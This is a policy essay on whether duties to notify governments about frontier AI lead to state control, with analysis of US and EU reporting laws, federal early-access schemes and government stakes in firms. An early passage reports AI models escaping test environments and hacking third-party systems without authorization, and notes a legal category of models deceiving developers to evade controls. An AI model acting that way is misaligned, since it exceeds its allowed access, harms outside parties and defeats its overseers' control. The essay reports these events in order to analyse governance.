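# Does Telling Governments About Powerful AI Lead to State Takeover?

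## What developers tell governments, and why

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and each learns what its newest model can do before outsiders do. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the United States and the European Union have tried to reduce this advantage through notification duties, which require developers to tell a government about a model's capabilities, risks or incidents. Supporters see notification as a mild form of oversight because the developer stays free to act. Critics fear that a government that learns early about a powerful capability will want it for itself.

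The case for telling an outsider starts from a conflict of interest. A company whose model can break into other people's computers could use it that way, and so could a few of its executives acting alone. If only the company knows what the model can do, nobody else can notice or prepare for misuse, or for harm caused by carelessness. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered third-party systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that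 report is right, the people at risk lacked knowledge that people inside the company had.

### Four kinds of telling

Public debate often fails to distinguish between a report of facts, an incident report, early access to the model and a request for permission, though each gives a government something very different. In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained but not released a model called Quill. In testing, Quill finds unknown flaws in the software that runs hospital networks and writes working attacks that exploit them.

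In a report of facts, the developer tells an agency that Quill exists and can find these flaws, how it scored in tests and which safeguards surround it. The agency's staff can then warn hospitals, question the developer or conclude that the safeguards are poor. The report doesn't enable them to find flaws themselves, but they learn which company to approach if they want more.

An incident report describes something that has already happened. If Quill got out of its test environment and into a supplier's server, its developer would tell the agency when this happened, what the model did and how engineers closed the hole. A dangerous model that never misbehaves doesn't trigger a report, so Quill's developer could have the best hacking system in the world for a year without having to file one.

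Early access means that a government uses or tests the model before release. Its main attraction is that officials no longer have to take the developer's word. But testing Quill's hacking ability also means using it, so a session that confirms Quill can find flaws in hospital software also produces a list of those flaws. If officials use Quill through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do and cut them off, but it can do neither if they have a copy of Quill's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

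A developer that asks an agency for permission gives it release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is released. An agency can have that power while knowing very little about Quill, or test Quill for weeks without having it. If the agency has not answered by its deadline, the developer may release the model under a testing scheme but must keep waiting under a licensing scheme.

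### The reporting laws

Most current rules concern facts and incidents. The June 2026 executive order is the exception, and it is voluntary.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
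| California SB 53, internal use | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks from meeting the threshold, or from knowing that the model will meet it | European Commission |
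| EU AI Act, incidents | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A developer volunteers a "covered frontier model" | Up to 30 days of access before release to other partners | Several federal agencies |

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, which state officials see at the same time as the public. They must report incidents to the state only if they are "critical safety incidents". These are death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that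 has materialized, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Quill's break-in at the supplier would probably not count unless Quill had also deceived its developer.

The duty on internal use comes closer to early notice. It applies to models that a company runs in-house, possibly long before release, where the conflict of interest is strongest. But the state gets a summary of the developer's own assessment, so a developer that sees no catastrophic risk in its use of Quill will have little to report. California may share what it receives with the federal government.

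Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's text closely. The two states' reporting rules differ mainly in their deadlines.

Developers notify the EU earlier, and on the basis of a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. They plan this amount in advance, so they often know before training ends, or even before it starts, that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission may therefore hear of Quill before anyone knows that it can hack, and learn only that a very large model is coming. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice provide more detail later, in a report on each model's risks and safeguards that they give to the AI Office at about the time of release. The Act's deadline for reporting incidents is vague, but the Code sets it at two days for serious disruption of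 critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The United States also once had a federal reporting duty. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests to the Department of Commerce. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute better known for giving the government power to direct private industry. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy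 Development and Use*.

### The June 2026 order

Seventeen months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that gives the government 30 days with each covered model. According to the consultancy EY, his administration had already announced voluntary agreements on 5 May, under which several leading developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, early access to their models. A draft of the order that leaked later that month would have given the government 90 days. Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the draft and the signed order.

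The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and the developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order sets conditions on confidentiality and use, and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

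The threshold is secret, so a developer has to describe its model to the government to find out whether the model is covered. Trump's order provides for using the models as well as testing them, although the stated use is defensive. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

Agencies had 60 days to write the detailed framework and met the deadline, according to a White House official in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,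 and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Outsiders know about the government's framework mostly through people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A model under review would spend 30 days in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could access it and detailed logs of who did. Various administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. These accounts don't specify whose machines would hold the model, so it is unclear whether a developer could withdraw it. Officials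 also asked companies for models as close to release as possible, which makes the tests more accurate but means the government sees little of what a company does with an unreleased model in the preceding months.

The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalty for staying out, but warned that companies that do so may lose ground in government contracts or in the choice of trusted partners. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute behind it, and the order invokes none. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government got one anyway. Its main evidence is the Commerce Department's decision of 12 June to apply export controls to two Anthropic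 models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. The think tank sees OpenAI's next release as a consequence. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although it had planned to release it to everyone. The think tank is a sharp critic of Trump, but OpenAI confirmed the request. Tech Policy Press drew the narrower lesson that nobody had defined when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. Without a rule that the developer may release the model on day 31, early access can become a request for permission with no change to the order's text.

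### The White House Accord

The next federal step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, contains no duty to notify a government. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The internal teams and auditors report to the board committee. The companies also promised to meet regularly about safety standards, and accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

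The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* pointed out that the Accord does not compel anyone to adopt the safeguards. In early December the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor may well catch carelessness. If the worry is that a company's own leadership will misuse a model, a committee of its board is a weak substitute for an outsider, though it gives the state nothing to take.

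### OpenAI's case for visibility

OpenAI made the fullest recent argument for telling the government more in a paper published on the day Trump signed the June order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the premise that elected governments, not any single company, should decide how fast AI advances, and argues that they cannot do this well without "visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving". Its most pressing example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI reports early signs of this in current systems and says that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. Governments also have resources that no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For example, a developer can test whether Quill finds flaws, but it takes an intelligence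 service to know whether a hostile state has already found the same ones.

On this basis, OpenAI proposes a stronger duty than any in the June order. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it, a rule the June scheme lacks. Because tests before release show little of what happens inside a company, outside assessors would also periodically examine powerful internal deployments and report their findings to CAISI.

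OpenAI has its own interest in the blueprint, which would override state laws on the same risks and leave the company with one set of rules. The blueprint appeared in a week when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was meeting congressional leaders, as Khan noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary under the same title. OpenAI's interest does not make its argument wrong. A legislature that knows nothing about Quill cannot regulate it sensibly, and the recent incidents suggest that companies' own accounts are not enough.

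What happens to the information afterwards is a harder problem, because denying CAISI a veto restrains only CAISI. Under the blueprint, CAISI would brief policymakers and coordinate with national security agencies. Some of those agencies have powers that CAISI lacks, and they have uses for Quill that CAISI doesn't. OpenAI itself recommends that the United States build up strategic computing capacity so that it can "evaluate, govern, and deploy frontier AI systems when national security demands it".

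## The argument that notification leads to seizure

Critics of notification fear that a government that starts by evaluating frontier models, as OpenAI recommends, will end by taking them for its own purposes. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. Notice tells the government something that it would not otherwise learn in time.
2. This knowledge raises the government's estimate of what control over the model is worth.
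3. The government has the means to take control.
4. Once it has control, it will exploit the capability more than restrain it.
5. The result is worse than if the developer had not told the government.

The argument concerns appropriation, which means any step by which a state takes the use, control or ownership of a capability from its developer. Ordering a developer to supply a model and seizing a company both count.

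In Quill's case, the developer reports to the government that the model can break into hospital networks. Officials at an intelligence agency realize that ministries abroad run the same software as the hospitals, and the government compels the developer to hand over a copy of the model. The agency keeps the software's flaws secret, because a repaired flaw is useless for spying, so hospitals at home stay exposed. If the developer had warned only the software's makers, they would have fixed the flaws.

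The argument fails if any of these steps is false. The report did little harm if the agency would have heard about Quill from someone else a week later, and it did good if officials would have used Quill mainly to protect hospitals. Whether the government has the legal means to take control, and whether state control is worse than private control, are large separate questions. But notification has little effect on the outcome unless premises 1 and 2 are true.

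### Thompson and Sacks on what companies say

One version of the argument came out of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Early in 2026 the department objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the limits, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. In early March Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Anthropic had misjudged its position. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson wrote that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). He accepted that current models do not rival the US military,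 but if they are on course to do so, he saw only two outcomes. Either Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of a 2 March interview, Thompson was describing how states behave and did not endorse the department's conduct. Readers disagreed about whether he endorsed it. The journalist Nilay Patel called the column a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations.

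In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect its citizens if it loses its monopoly on force. He therefore thinks any state will try to seize frontier AI in some way once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Policy researchers had raised the possibility two years earlier in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which describes a hypothetical model that does five to ten years of military research in one year. The paper suggests that such a model would warrant considerable oversight by national security agencies, "if not outright nationalization".

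These writers make a good case that a state will want control of a decisive military technology, but they don't show that notification leads to seizure. The Department of Defense already had Claude in its own systems, and Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits provoked the department. On Thompson's account, a developer that reports to the state might be safer from seizure, since reporting is one way to accept the state's authority. Thompson also sees a limit to the nuclear comparison. The US government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from the beginning. Frontier AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and companies can pay for that only by selling to everyone. A government that seized a developer and cut off its customers would have to fund the work itself.

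Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames AI companies' public statements for the appeal of government ownership. In June 2026 he was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half ownership of the companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks acknowledged the idea appealed even to conservatives, and that he blamed chief executives who had talked up AI's risks, including massive job losses, without explaining its benefits. He still opposed the bill, because he thought nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. Alex Karp of Palantir, a defence software company, had made a similar prediction. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and also turns its back on the military should expect nationalization.

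In this version of the argument, the pressure comes from voters. Public statements make people fear for their jobs and give campaigners something to quote, which a confidential report on Quill's hacking scores would not do. In October 2026, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called AI a weapon of mass destruction and used one of Anthropic's proposals against the company. Anthropic had suggested that regulators block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and Ackerman read this as permission to harm up to 50.

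Sacks has also given an example that is closer to notification, in which a developer told officials directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". But no law required the visit, and Anthropic was also warning the public about Mythos that spring, so the episode can't show what a confidential notice alone would have done.

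### Visibility as the first stage

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written after Trump's June order, predicts that US government involvement in AI labs will grow in stages, with notification as part of the first. That stage is visibility, through mandatory reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which officials would gain access to training runs, restrict who may use certain models and have a say over dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology. The third is operational integration, in which developers would run classified projects, depend on defence contracts and allocate computing capacity as the government directs. According to the essay, Washington would seriously consider ownership only if these measures fell short or a crisis intervened. The more likely end point, it argues,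 is a lasting arrangement like the defence industry, with private companies under heavy state direction.

In the essay's account, disputes cause the escalation. When officials see a model that worries them and find that nobody has clear authority to stop it, they ask for that authority. The essay's example is Fable 5, which the government restricted after Anthropic had judged it ready. By October, Conner was describing the federal testing framework as a "de facto" licensing system, which would put the United States at the stage of conditional permission.

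The argument describes the direction of US policy well but is weaker on causes. Trump revoked Biden's federal reporting duty without replacing it, yet his administration was restricting releases within a year and a half. Integration was also already under way, with Claude running in classified systems before the dispute with the Department of Defense began. The US government evidently didn't need a federal reporting law to reach the later stages.

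China requires AI developers to register their models, and it also steers the developers through procurement and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that these tools give Beijing less need to seize a company. If so, China's example supports the fear of appropriation in the broad sense but weakens the fear of outright nationalization.

### What notice adds

Once a model is on sale, a notice adds little to what officials can already learn. They can read the announcement and buy the product, and agencies with contracts learn by using it. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA, according to the Cairo Review. Cloud companies that host models also notice problems, and Amazon Web Services reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Employees leak information, and intelligence agencies have their own ways of getting it. Developers also volunteer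 a lot of information. The Miami Herald reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos, including its offensive uses, before giving it to a limited group of outsiders.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, suggests one reason a company might brief the government. The company in the scenario shows the government its newest model because the executive branch is almost the only actor that can still stop the company, and might be displeased to find out some other way. A company that reasons like this would tell the government even if no law required it.

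Outsiders cannot buy or test a model that a company uses only in-house. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project guessed that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. It predicted that companies would lengthen this gap as they approached AGI, meaning AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task. If the guess is roughly right, notice of an in-house model could give officials several months' more warning than a product launch would.

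Current law may not provide those months. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both address internal use without specifying what developers should disclose about it, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that developers report which tasks internally deployed models do, how long they work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and any sudden jumps in abilities such as hacking. An overseer badly needs to know about such jumps, and an intelligence agency would be at least as glad to have that information. Better reporting laws would therefore make premise 1 more plausible.

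Whether a notice arrives "in time" also depends on what the government wants to do. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can restrain dangerous AI far more easily before training than after it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips, but a handful can run the finished model. A state that deletes a model may also be unable to prove to other states that no copies remain. A report on a finished Quill is therefore late for this kind of restraint, though early enough for anyone who wants to use Quill. The EU's notice, which is based on computing power, can arrive in time to prevent the training and gives an ambitious agency much less information.

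### What knowledge does to the government's estimate

Events after the Mythos briefing lend premise 2 some support. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model by 17 April. Even Sacks, who complains of a "moral panic" about AI, put Mythos "at the level of a cyber weapon" in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. But O'Brien describes officials as increasingly concerned since Anthropic's warning, and concern about a model may not make them want to use it. Knowing that Quill can enter hospital networks gives the government a reason to lock it away as well as a reason to use it.

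Premise 2 cannot be true of every notice, because some reports reveal a powerful model and others show that a much-rumoured model is ordinary. A government that reasons well cannot expect reports to raise its estimates on average, because if it expected that, it should have raised them already. But reports can show it which models are worth taking. Suppose officials would take a model only if they thought it more likely than not to be decisive, and they give each new model a one in ten chance. Without reports, they would take none. With accurate reports, they would take the one in ten that is decisive. If officials were frightened and gave each model a six in ten chance, they would take every model without reports, but accurate reports would lead them to leave four in ten alone. So notice makes seizure more likely when the government underrates AI and less likely when it overrates AI.

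A high estimate doesn't always lead to seizure, either. In *AI 2027*, the briefing moves AI from fifth to second among the administration's priorities, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. When someone raises the possibility of nationalization, the president's advisers reply that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's defence contract. The scene is fictional, but the advisers' reasoning is realistic. A government that values a model highly also wants its successors, and may doubt that it could build them itself.

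### The danger of a late surprise

The best reply to the whole argument is that keeping governments uninformed is also dangerous. The Cairo Review essay names four developments that could push Washington toward operational integration or beyond: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, military dependence on AI, a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, and "loss of visibility". Loss of visibility occurs when regulators learn too late about a major training run, a leap in capability or a release, or cannot evaluate it for themselves. The essay treats visibility as the first step toward state control, but it also warns that losing visibility could speed up the move to state control.

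The two claims are compatible when notice is compared with what officials would do without it. If officials have known about Quill for months, they have had time to get hospital software repaired and to agree on conditions with the developer. If they first hear of Quill after an attack, they have had no time for either, may suspect the developer of hiding more, and are likely to use whatever powers are available. The essay presents this as the characteristic American risk, in which companies keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces a "rushed, legally improvised" intervention.

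The strength of the reply depends on how likely a late discovery is. If Quill's developer could keep its secret until several rivals had similar models, officials would gain less by seizing any one of them. A harsh response may also restrain the company. The AI Futures Project supposes that if a company has not told the president about its project and an employee speaks out, the president might shut the project down. If the company had privately told the president and persuaded the president that secrecy was necessary, the president might instead regard the employee as a traitor. Private notice would then have made the president the company's accomplice without any seizure, while Congress and the public remained uninformed. The AI Futures Project therefore favours reports to the public.

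### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers can show how these considerations combine. Suppose the Quill case ends in one of three ways: a government takeover, useful restraint (hospitals repair their software before anyone can release Quill), or neither. If the developer notifies the government, there is a 30% chance of takeover and a 40% chance of useful restraint.

If the developer stays silent, the government has a 60% chance of finding out late. A government that finds out late takes over in 40% of cases and achieves useful restraint in only 20%, because it has had no time to prepare. A government that never finds out does neither. If the developer stays silent, the chance of takeover is therefore 24% (60% × 40%) and the chance of useful restraint is 12% (60% × 20%).

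Notice adds 6 percentage points to the chance of takeover and 28 to the chance of restraint. Notice is therefore better even if a takeover is four times as bad as restraint is good, since 4 × 6 is 24, which is less than 28. Silence is better if a takeover is five times as bad, since 5 × 6 is 30.

The table compares this base case with three others, all of them equally invented.

| Case | Takeover with notice | Takeover with silence | Restraint with notice | Restraint with silence | Change from notice, in points |
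|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30% | 24% | 40% | 12% | Takeover +6, restraint +28 |
| Leaky company | 30% | 36% | 40% | 18% | Takeover −6, restraint +22 |
| Grasping government | 60% | 54% | 35% | 7% | Takeover +6, restraint +28 |
| Reluctant government | 8% | 1% | 12% | 10% | Takeover +7, restraint +2 |

The leaky company differs from the base case only in that the government has a 90% chance of finding out late. Here, notice reduces the risk of takeover, in line with the late-surprise reply. Notice is safer than silence when the chance of late discovery is above 75%, the point at which both carry a 30% risk.

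A takeover is twice as likely under the grasping government as in the base case, but the conclusion is the same because notification changes the chances of takeover and restraint by the same amounts. Takeovers are rare under the reluctant government, but notification causes nearly all of them and does little to increase restraint. Anyone who thinks a takeover is at least a third as bad as restraint is good should therefore prefer not to notify the reluctant government.

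The case against notification depends on how much notice raises the chance of takeover, not on how high that chance is overall. If Thompson and Smith are right that a state will take any decisive technology whatever its makers do, the chance is high with or without notice, and a reporting law deserves little of the blame. Critics therefore have to find governments that took something they would have missed without notice, or would have noticed only when it was no longer worth taking.

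## Degrees of state control, from early access to ownership

Appropriation ranges from an agency trying out Quill for a fortnight to a government buying the company that developed it. Both gain something from the developer, but the agency cannot order Quill's engineers to build a successor. Forms of appropriation differ in who decides how the model is used, who holds its weights, who profits from it and how hard they are to reverse.

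Early access ends when the model goes on sale. After that, a government can still have priority as a customer, buying the model on terms other customers don't get, such as reserved computing capacity or a version that refuses fewer requests. The developer can turn down early access or priority, but it has no choice under release authority or when the government compels changes to the model. Such changes could make Quill refuse to write attacks on hospital software, or stop refusing when a spy agency asks.

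Under operational integration, the company stays private, but its staff, computers or research become part of the government's operations, and officials direct some of the work. Under part-ownership, the state owns some of the shares. Under full ownership, it owns the whole company or its main assets, which is nationalization in the ordinary sense.

| Degree | Who decides on use | Who holds the weights | Who profits | How hard to undo |
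|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | The developer and the government, by agreement | The developer, unless the government receives a copy | The developer | Easy on the developer's servers; a copy may be impossible to recall |
| Priority as a customer | The government for its own use, within the contract; the developer for everyone else's | The developer or a cloud company, sometimes the government | The developer | Fairly easy until agencies depend on the model |
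| Release authority | The government decides who may use the model | The developer | The developer, minus lost sales | The government can lift a ban in a day; the developer needs a court or a legislature |
| Compelled changes | The government, on the points it orders | The developer | The developer | Technically easy if the developer kept the old version |
| Operational integration | Both, with officials directing the government's projects | Often both | The developer, increasingly from public contracts | Slow, because each side depends on the other |
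| Part-ownership | The company's managers, unless the state has enough votes or a veto | The developer | All shareholders, including the state | The state can sell, though a large sale takes time |
| Full ownership | The government | The government | The state | Very hard; a sale needs buyers and a staff that has stayed |

Some rows of the table give a state less control than the rows above them. A state with release authority could stop Quill's release without owning any of its developer, but a state with 5% of the developer's ordinary shares could not.

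### Cheng and Katzke's forecast

In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gradually gain control over private AI companies by adding policy tools, without taking the companies over. They called this soft nationalization. They were arguing against the idea that the government would soon merge the leading developers into one project like the Manhattan Project.

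Cheng and Katzke sorted the tools into thirteen sets, most of them running from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from reports on usage and incidents to officials who work permanently inside a lab, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Limits on customers go from requiring disclosure of the major ones to making a government agency the sole distributor. Other sets cover training runs, computing power, security clearances for staff, secrecy of research and a switch that would let an agency shut down a running model. The financial tools include minority stakes of 10 to 25%, "golden shares" that carry a veto over major decisions, majority stakes and complete buyouts.

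They thought a single takeover unlikely partly because of its scale. Frontier AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding, and companies such as Google and Microsoft had tied their AI labs closely to the rest of their businesses. They also expected officials to worry that a state monopoly would destroy the competition that had put American companies ahead. Their strongest argument was that outright nationalization would be a last resort because the government could get what it wanted without ownership. For example, it could restrict exports to keep a model from China, or pay for a military version.

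One early critic objected that these obstacles would stop a government only if it saw AI as an ordinary industry. A government that expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would find the money and the legal arguments, the critic argued. In reply, Cheng and Katzke's side questioned what a government would gain from ownership if it already had the controls it cared about. They also expected state involvement to grow over two to five years, with officials trying measures short of ownership along the way.

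Two years later, the forecast's broad outline has held up well. The US government has arranged early access to new models and limited releases by both Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House directive also ordered national security agencies to deploy commercial AI models faster, according to Asianet Newsable. None of this required the state to own a developer.

The forecast was less accurate about motives. Cheng and Katzke thought these tools had more to do with the government's interest in national security than with its interest in economic stability. But most of the 2026 proposals for public stakes came from politicians who wanted a share of the profits or were worried about jobs.

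Their term is also very broad, and the tools it covers include reporting requirements. As one reader pointed out, most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized. If a duty to report already counts as a mild form of nationalization, then notification leads to nationalization by definition, and no evidence could refute the critics. The critics' claim is only worth testing if telling the government about Quill falls outside the scale, as it does in the table.

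### Intel: a tenth of the shares and hardly any votes

Government shareholding is the hardest case to place on this scale, because a state can own much of a company without making any of its decisions. The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel comes close to this. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, describes an agreement of 22 August 2025 under which Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department. In return, the government would pay Intel $8.9 billion, most of it subsidies already awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports chip manufacturing.

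The shares amounted to 9.9% of the company. In its announcement, Intel called the stake passive, with no seat on the board and no governance or information rights. The department must vote as the board recommends, unless the law requires otherwise or the vote would violate the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained that Trump had handed over billions "with no meaningful strings attached".

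However, the government had considerable power over Intel before it held any shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes documents from a shareholder lawsuit that WIRED had reported on. Intel's notes record a Commerce Department lawyer warning the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary sent to the directors, the lawyer accepted that they could refuse but said that refusal would have unpredictable consequences. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. The shareholder who sued calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

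One part of the agreement also gives the government influence without a vote. Intel's managers can still sell the foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, but if Intel's share of it falls below 51% within five years, the department may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the government's 433.3 million shares at about $24 billion in early November, or roughly $55 a share. At that price, the government would gain a further $8.5 billion or so at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

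The stake is easier to undo than most of the other steps. The department could not transfer its shares for the first year, and may now sell them in large offerings to many investors. Their value has swung from about $61 billion in June 2026 to less than half that in November.

### Stakes in AI developers

On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make Americans partners in "this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute that the administration already had stakes in about 20 private companies. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that the president had voluntary stakes in mind and was mainly interested in profit. He has not said publicly what voting rights the stakes would carry.

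OpenAI had been promoting a similar idea since 2025. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Altman had proposed that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a public fund. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays state residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's own 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress, unlike the Intel stake, which had a basis in the CHIPS Act. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" to win favour. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

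By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a deal with any developer. The reports on OpenAI's offer don't mention voting rights, but 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything. Even a much larger block of ordinary shares might not decide a vote at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special "Class F" share.

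A small stake could still change how the government behaves as a regulator. When the offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If a long delay cut the company's value by 2%, a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $850 million by ordering it. That is a trivial sum in the federal budget, but Trump has boasted about his return on Intel, and a president who sees the share price as a measure of his success may not want to lower it. A small stake would add almost nothing to the state's power to use Quill, but it would give the state a reason to allow Quill's release.

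### Sanders's half

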